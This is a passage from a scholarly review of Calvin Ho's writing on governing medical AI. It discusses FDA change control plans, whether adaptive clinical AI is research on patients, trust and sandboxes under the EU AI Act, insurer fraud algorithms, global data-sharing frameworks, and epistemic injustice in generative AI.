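Risk regulation could achieve much of what Ho wants without relying on a human right. Nurses and patients often see a device fail before its manufacturer does, so even a regulator concerned only with safety has a reason to listen to them. It could publish accuracy figures for different groups of patients, put patients on its advisory panels and make hospitals report errors.

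American rules have moved in this direction, at least on changes to devices. Ho described the "predetermined change control plan" as an FDA proposal, but Congress had authorized such plans in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, ten months before his paper appeared. The FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024. In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will carry out and test them, and their likely effects. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but it generally needs one for a significant change outside the plan.

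For the retinal software, a company might get permission to retrain on images from a new type of camera if the new version passes a stated accuracy test. This is risk regulation for a device that changes, and Ho thought such regulation was unlikely to work without "rights-based elements". But the plan is still an arrangement between the company and the FDA, so his point about participation still applies.

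International principles have developed in a similar way. In 2021 the American, Canadian and British regulators issued ten principles of good machine learning practice, one of which is to use expertise from several disciplines throughout a product's life. According to *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, a review of AI for medical images, the international regulators' forum harmonized them in a final document in 2025. Ho suggests that the forum could count as a regulatory network. If so, it is a network of regulators in which patients still have little part.

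The rights claim is most useful on the question of access. Regulating the risks of devices does nothing for someone with diabetes whose district has no eye clinic and no screening software, whereas a right to the benefits of science at least gives them a claim on the state. A right would also make participation harder to drop when it became slow or expensive. These are good reasons to take the right seriously, but they don't show that safety regulation fails without it.

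### Patients as research subjects

Four researchers at Monash gave the divide between research and treatment much more weight. In *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?*, Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues (2024) found a "strong prima facie case" that regulators should treat continuous learning in medical AI as research, and the patients involved as research subjects. They made an exception for learning that serves only the patient who supplies the data, as when an implant adjusts to one person's epileptic seizures. A prima facie case holds unless stronger reasons defeat it, so they were not calling for a ban.

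Their main reason is that if training a system on patients' data is research before its release, it is still research afterwards. The patient usually gains nothing from it, since a locked system would give the same diagnosis. The company does benefit, and it might encourage doctors to use the system on people with rare conditions because their data is valuable.

Ethics boards would then have to review these systems, and patients would normally have to give written consent, although a board could accept spoken consent or waive the requirement where the risk is low. Pooling data from many hospitals would also be harder to justify. An update can improve the average result but make the system worse for some of the patients whose data helped train it.

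Sparrow and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had discussed their question before. They did not cite Ho, whose chapter on continuous learning and the research–therapy divide had come out three years earlier. Their claim is still fair if read narrowly, because Ho did not ask whether the patients were research subjects.

The main disagreement is over the old distinction between research and care. Ho thinks continuous learning is a reason to rethink it, and he looks favourably on "learning healthcare systems", in which hospitals produce knowledge as part of ordinary care. Sparrow and colleagues accept that such systems blur the distinction, but argue that it still protects people. Patients need to know whether they are dealing with a doctor, who should put them first, or a researcher, who may properly be after new findings.

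On this point Sparrow and colleagues have the better argument. Even if patient representatives had a seat in a regulatory network, the woman in the clinic might still not be told that her scan is also training a product, or be allowed to refuse. An authorized change plan would not solve this either, because it deals with whether the next version will be safe. But consent forms would not give her a say in which diseases companies work on or which clinics get the software, and Ho wants participation to address those questions.

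One option from Sparrow and colleagues could accommodate both. A company would let only some of its devices learn, treat that learning as research, and pass the results to the other devices later. For the retinal software, a few clinics would ask patients for consent and send in their images under an ethics board's supervision, while the rest used a locked version. Patients and clinicians could help choose the participating clinics, so that the software did not learn only from the people who were easiest to recruit.

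## Trust and public participation in health AI

Ho wants patients to help govern AI because of the right to science, and also because people are reluctant to share their data or accept new technology if they don't trust those in charge of it. His argument depends on the difference between trust, trustworthiness and reliability.

Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust*, use the example of a hospital to distinguish reliability, trustworthiness and trust. The hospital is reliable if its procedures tell nurses, pharmacists and doctors who does what, are up to date, and cover everything patients are likely to need. A patient may still not trust it because she doubts that the staff care about patients or will follow the procedures faithfully. The hospital is trustworthy if it deserves her trust on those points too. The patient decides whether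 to trust it, and she may mistakenly trust a bad hospital or avoid a good one.

Philosophers disagree about whether people can trust a machine or only rely on it. Ho and Caals think trust can extend to institutions and perhaps to AI systems.

### Four safeguards in health insurance

Ho's earlier paper on trust, *Ensuring trustworthy use of artificial intelligence and big data analytics* (Ho, Ali and Caals, 2020), was about insurers and their customers. Ho wrote it with Caals and Joseph Ali, who worked on international health at Johns Hopkins University. They started from the fact that insurers and customers each know things the other doesn't. They considered an insurer's use of AI trustworthy if the people affected or a governing body could validate the result, and they proposed four safeguards.

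Suppose an algorithm flags a woman's claim for physiotherapy as probable fraud. Ho and his co-authors use fraud detection as an example under data governance, but this case illustrates all four safeguards.

Data governance determines whether the insurer may reject her claim without a human decision. EU data protection law allows fully automated decisions with serious effects only if a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. The insurer must also check the system regularly, tell her about it and give her a simple way to challenge the result. Ho and colleagues conclude that an insurer may not deny a claim by algorithm alone, which is slightly too strong given the exceptions they list. The law is stricter about health data, but explicit consent can still be enough.

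Transparent rules determine what the algorithm may consider. American law lets health insurers use only five factors to set premiums, including age, location and tobacco use. A fraud detector could use many more, and some, such as a postcode, may stand in for race. One widely used American health algorithm gave Black patients the same risk scores as white patients who were much healthier.

The third safeguard is participation, in which insured people would help decide which of their data an insurer could combine and on what terms. For example, the woman and other customers might let the insurer compare claims with clinic bookings but not with data from their phones. Ho and his co-authors expect this to reduce bias and increase confidence, but they do not say how the customers would decide. Someone who needs insurance is also in a weak position to refuse.

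Finally, insurers and regulators would work together to make the analysis transparent and accurate. A regulator could compare the flagged claims with those that investigators later confirmed as fraud. This comparison would matter most if the algorithm had been trained on past investigations, because it might have learned whom investigators tended to suspect.

### The AI Act as an environment of trust

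By 2024 Ho and Caals had shifted their focus from the relationship between two parties to the system around them. They read the EU's AI Act, a general law that sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, as an attempt to create an "epistemic environment of trust". The phrase describes conditions in which people can sensibly rely on AI without investigating it themselves. For example, a patient who can't check the software that analyzes her scan relies on the company to test it and on regulators to oversee the company.

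She still needs some sign that they have done it. Ho and Caals call such signs "proxies of trustworthiness", a term from Kate Harvey and Graeme Laurie's work on medical research. In that work, the proxies include consent, anonymization and public engagement. Under the AI Act, they include risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and the CE mark, which manufacturers put on products that meet EU requirements.

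Ho and Caals pick out four features of the regime:

- Oversight: the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, writes templates, develops ways to classify powerful general-purpose models and supports national investigations.
- Collaborative governance: a board of member states, a panel of independent scientists and a forum with members from industry, academia and civil society give advice.
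- Risk management: providers of high-risk systems must look for risks and reduce them throughout a system's life.
- Support for innovation: the law leaves room for research and divides supervision between EU and national authorities to avoid duplication.

They connect these features to seven ethical principles that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019. Some of the connections are loose. They place the AI Office's work under "human agency and oversight", but that principle is about people controlling AI systems, and a questionnaire template doesn't give a doctor control over one. The advisory forum is a better example of wide participation, although its permanent members are two EU agencies and three standards bodies, none of which represents patients.

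Ho and Caals published their paper in June 2024, just before the final Act, and worked from a text of that April. The main article numbers they cite are still correct, including Article 57 on sandboxes and Articles 60 and 61 on real-world testing and consent. A few other references are out of date. Health insurance is now in point 5(c) of Annex III, not "5(ca)", their Title III is now Chapter III, and the scientific panel has its own provision in Article 68.

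The EU AI Act's core duties for high-risk systems, which include risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight, do not apply yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that price health insurance, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The later date covers medical devices. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lawmakers blamed delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI already apply, and medical devices must still meet the EU's separate device law, but much of the environment that Ho and Caals describe does not exist yet.

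The Act may never fully cover the fraud algorithm. It treats AI that assesses risk or sets prices in health insurance as high-risk, but a private insurer's tool for catching false claims probably falls outside that category. If a public insurer used the same tool to withdraw benefits, the tool would probably fall under a different high-risk category.

### Sandboxes and real-world testing

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting in which a company develops or tests a new product under special rules. Under the EU's AI Act, every member state must set up at least one for AI, alone or with other member states. The company and the regulator agree on a plan, and if the company follows it in good faith, the regulator can't fine it under the Act. The company remains liable for damage to other people. Real-world testing, which can take place inside or outside a sandbox, means trying a system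 in ordinary conditions before it goes on the market.

Ho and Caals call these settings "special" trust domains because the usual proxies may be inadequate there. A CE mark shows that a finished product meets known requirements. An experimental product has no mark, and the regulator may still be learning what to require. The people involved must negotiate what they expect from one another and adjust those expectations during testing, which Ho and Caals call "participatory trust". For example, with retinal software that keeps learning, a company and a regulator might agree on how far accuracy could fall before the learning had to stop.

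But patients have only a small part in this. The company and the authority agree the sandbox plan between themselves, although they may involve civil society groups. The company may also reuse health data that someone else collected for another purpose, if the project serves an important public interest such as detecting disease. The conditions are strict, but they do not include the patients' agreement. The company must keep the data in an isolated system, delete it afterwards and make no decisions about the patients from it.

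People have more power in real-world tests. They must give informed consent, and they can withdraw without giving a reason and ask the company to disregard the AI's output. Ho and Caals write that testers may proceed without consent if seeking it would make the test impossible and the test would have no negative effect on the person. In the final Act, this exception applies only to law enforcement, so patients have more protection than Ho and Caals describe. Still, patients accept or refuse a plan that others have written. Ho and Caals expect more negotiation than in traditional medical research, but the Act does not require companies to negotiate with patients.

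When they wrote, the rules on testing outside a sandbox covered stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for insurance, but not AI in medical devices. The European Union extended the rules to AI in medical devices in 2026 and left other laws on device testing in place. The change makes their account of special domains more relevant to hospitals than it was in 2024.

Ho's idea of participation had narrowed. In 2020 he wanted insured people in general to have a say over their data, but by 2024 he applied participatory trust mainly to products being tested. This is more realistic, since few patients want to negotiate over every program their hospital uses. But the 2020 proposal would have done more for the woman whose insurer rejects her claim, since she never took part in a test.

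### Acceptable risk and relationships in care

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the EU confused trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The Commission's proposal treated AI as trustworthy if its remaining risks were acceptable, and left that judgment mostly to developers. In their view, nobody can establish trustworthiness once and for all before a product goes on sale, because it depends on continuing checks, communication and accountability. People who have suffered discrimination may also have good reason to distrust a sign that satisfies experts. (Laux and his co-authors studied the 2021 proposal and AI in public institutions, so their criticism does not automatically apply to the final Act or to private clinics.)

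Ho and Caals think the Act uses acceptable risk to align AI systems and regulation, but does not equate acceptable risk with trustworthiness. They add that the Act seeks to create an environment of trust rather than to engineer trust.

A fuller reply to Laux and his co-authors is possible, though they do not make it. The final Act treats trustworthiness as more than a label given to a product once, because it requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life and to monitor it after sale. It also gives people a right to complain and, in some cases, a right to an explanation.

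This leaves open who judges the risk. An independent body normally assesses medical devices in the higher risk classes, and would check the retinal software before it reached patients. But the provider of a system that prices health insurance may check its own compliance, without any outside review. Laux and his co-authors are right about the insurance system, even if the Act does better with devices.

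It is also unclear whether the Act aims at human trust. The Digital Constitutionalist's *Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026) points out that the Act promotes trustworthy AI but sets no explicit policy goal for trust between people or in institutions. Ho and Caals note that "trust" and related words appear more than 20 times in the Act, but a law can refer often to trustworthy products without having a plan for how patients come to trust them.

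*The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and Trust* (2024), by Barry Solaiman, who spoke at Ho's 2023 conference, discusses a different criticism, that the Act pays too little attention to the ethical and relational side of trust. In healthcare, trust also depends on personal contact and on how patients see the intentions of the people behind the technology. Solaiman proposes a Bill of Rights for AI in healthcare that would include measures to build trust.

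Ho and Caals did not answer this either. They could say that no product law can make a doctor kind, and that the Act leaves medical ethics and other laws in place. That would be a fair defence of the Act, but their theory would still have no proxy for care, the part of trustworthiness that their hospital example was meant to bring out. In that example, good procedures establish reliability, but the patient still wants to know whether the staff care. A CE mark, like those procedures, is evidence of reliability rather than care.

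### Sharing data and benefits between countries

Countries distrust one another too. During the bird flu emergency of 2006, Indonesia refused to share its virus samples with WHO unless it was assured a share of the benefits. Companies had used material from WHO's network to make vaccines. In 2011, the dispute led to a WHO framework for sharing viruses and benefits, but it covers only influenza viruses that could cause a human pandemic.

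Ho (2022) used this history in *Operationalizing “One Health” as “One Digital Health” Through a Global Framework* to argue that AI needs fairer rules on data. The idea of One Digital Health came from *One Digital Health* (Benis, Tamburis and colleagues, 2021). To predict an outbreak, an AI system might need data on patients, livestock, wildlife and land use. But patients fear discrimination, researchers in poorer countries often get little credit for sharing, and governments fear that others will take the profits.

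The Convention on Biological Diversity lets countries set terms for access to their plants, animals and microbes, but it was designed for physical samples. A laboratory can now send a virus's genetic sequence abroad as a file without sending the virus. Ho therefore proposed a framework that would cover all genetic material and data, human or not. It would add ethics, including fair sharing of benefits, to the usual technical principles for managing data, and would rely less on separate contracts between countries.

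Ho favours federated data systems, in which each institution keeps its own data and authorized users access it through shared software. For example, an Indonesian hospital could let a foreign team analyse its scans without sending them abroad, and keep a record of who used them.

The German National Academy of Sciences wanted genetic sequence data to remain free and open. It pointed out that more than half the users of the main open databases were in the Global South, so new barriers could hurt the countries Ho wants to help. Ho replies that wealthy countries still control these databases. He also points to GISAID, a database that requires users to identify themselves and credit the laboratories that supplied the data. Its collection of COVID-19 virus sequences became the most comprehensive.

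That is good evidence that some control can encourage sharing. It isn't decisive, because Ho also reports that researchers think GISAID's limits on redistributing data may have slowed their work. A federated system can record where data came from, but it doesn't determine what the source country should get in return. Ho leaves open how large that country's share should be and who should pay.

### Generative AI and whose knowledge counts

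Participation does little for people if nobody believes them. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls a wrong done to people as knowers "epistemic injustice". A doctor commits it, for instance, by taking a patient's account of her pain less seriously because of her accent.

*Generative AI and the Foregrounding of Epistemic Injustice in Bioethics* (Ho, 2023) responded to an article on ChatGPT by I. Glenn Cohen, who also spoke at the 2023 conference. Ho accepted that generative AI could help doctors interpret data from many sources with a simple query, and could supply researchers with synthetic data. But existing data may be seriously biased because it lacks gender, ethnic, racial, social or religious diversity. He thought many of the problems people expected from the technology already existed, and that it made them more visible.

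Ho also argues that his own field, bioethics, does not adequately account for how power and bias affect the production and spread of knowledge, and that marginalized people still lack the capability to participate. Better training data would not be enough to fix this. Suppose an insurer uses a language model to summarize a woman's physiotherapy claim, and the summary wrongly calls her account inconsistent. More diverse data might make the mistake less likely, but she would also need to see the summary and have someone with authority listen to her correction.

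*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, by Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, later described the harms in more detail. It distinguishes four cases: AI amplifies prejudice about whom to believe, people use AI to discredit others, AI misinterprets people's experiences, and AI gives people unequal access to information. The paper is more useful than Ho's commentary for testing a model, but less useful to an ethics committee, because Ho's point raises the question of who chose the members and whom they consulted.
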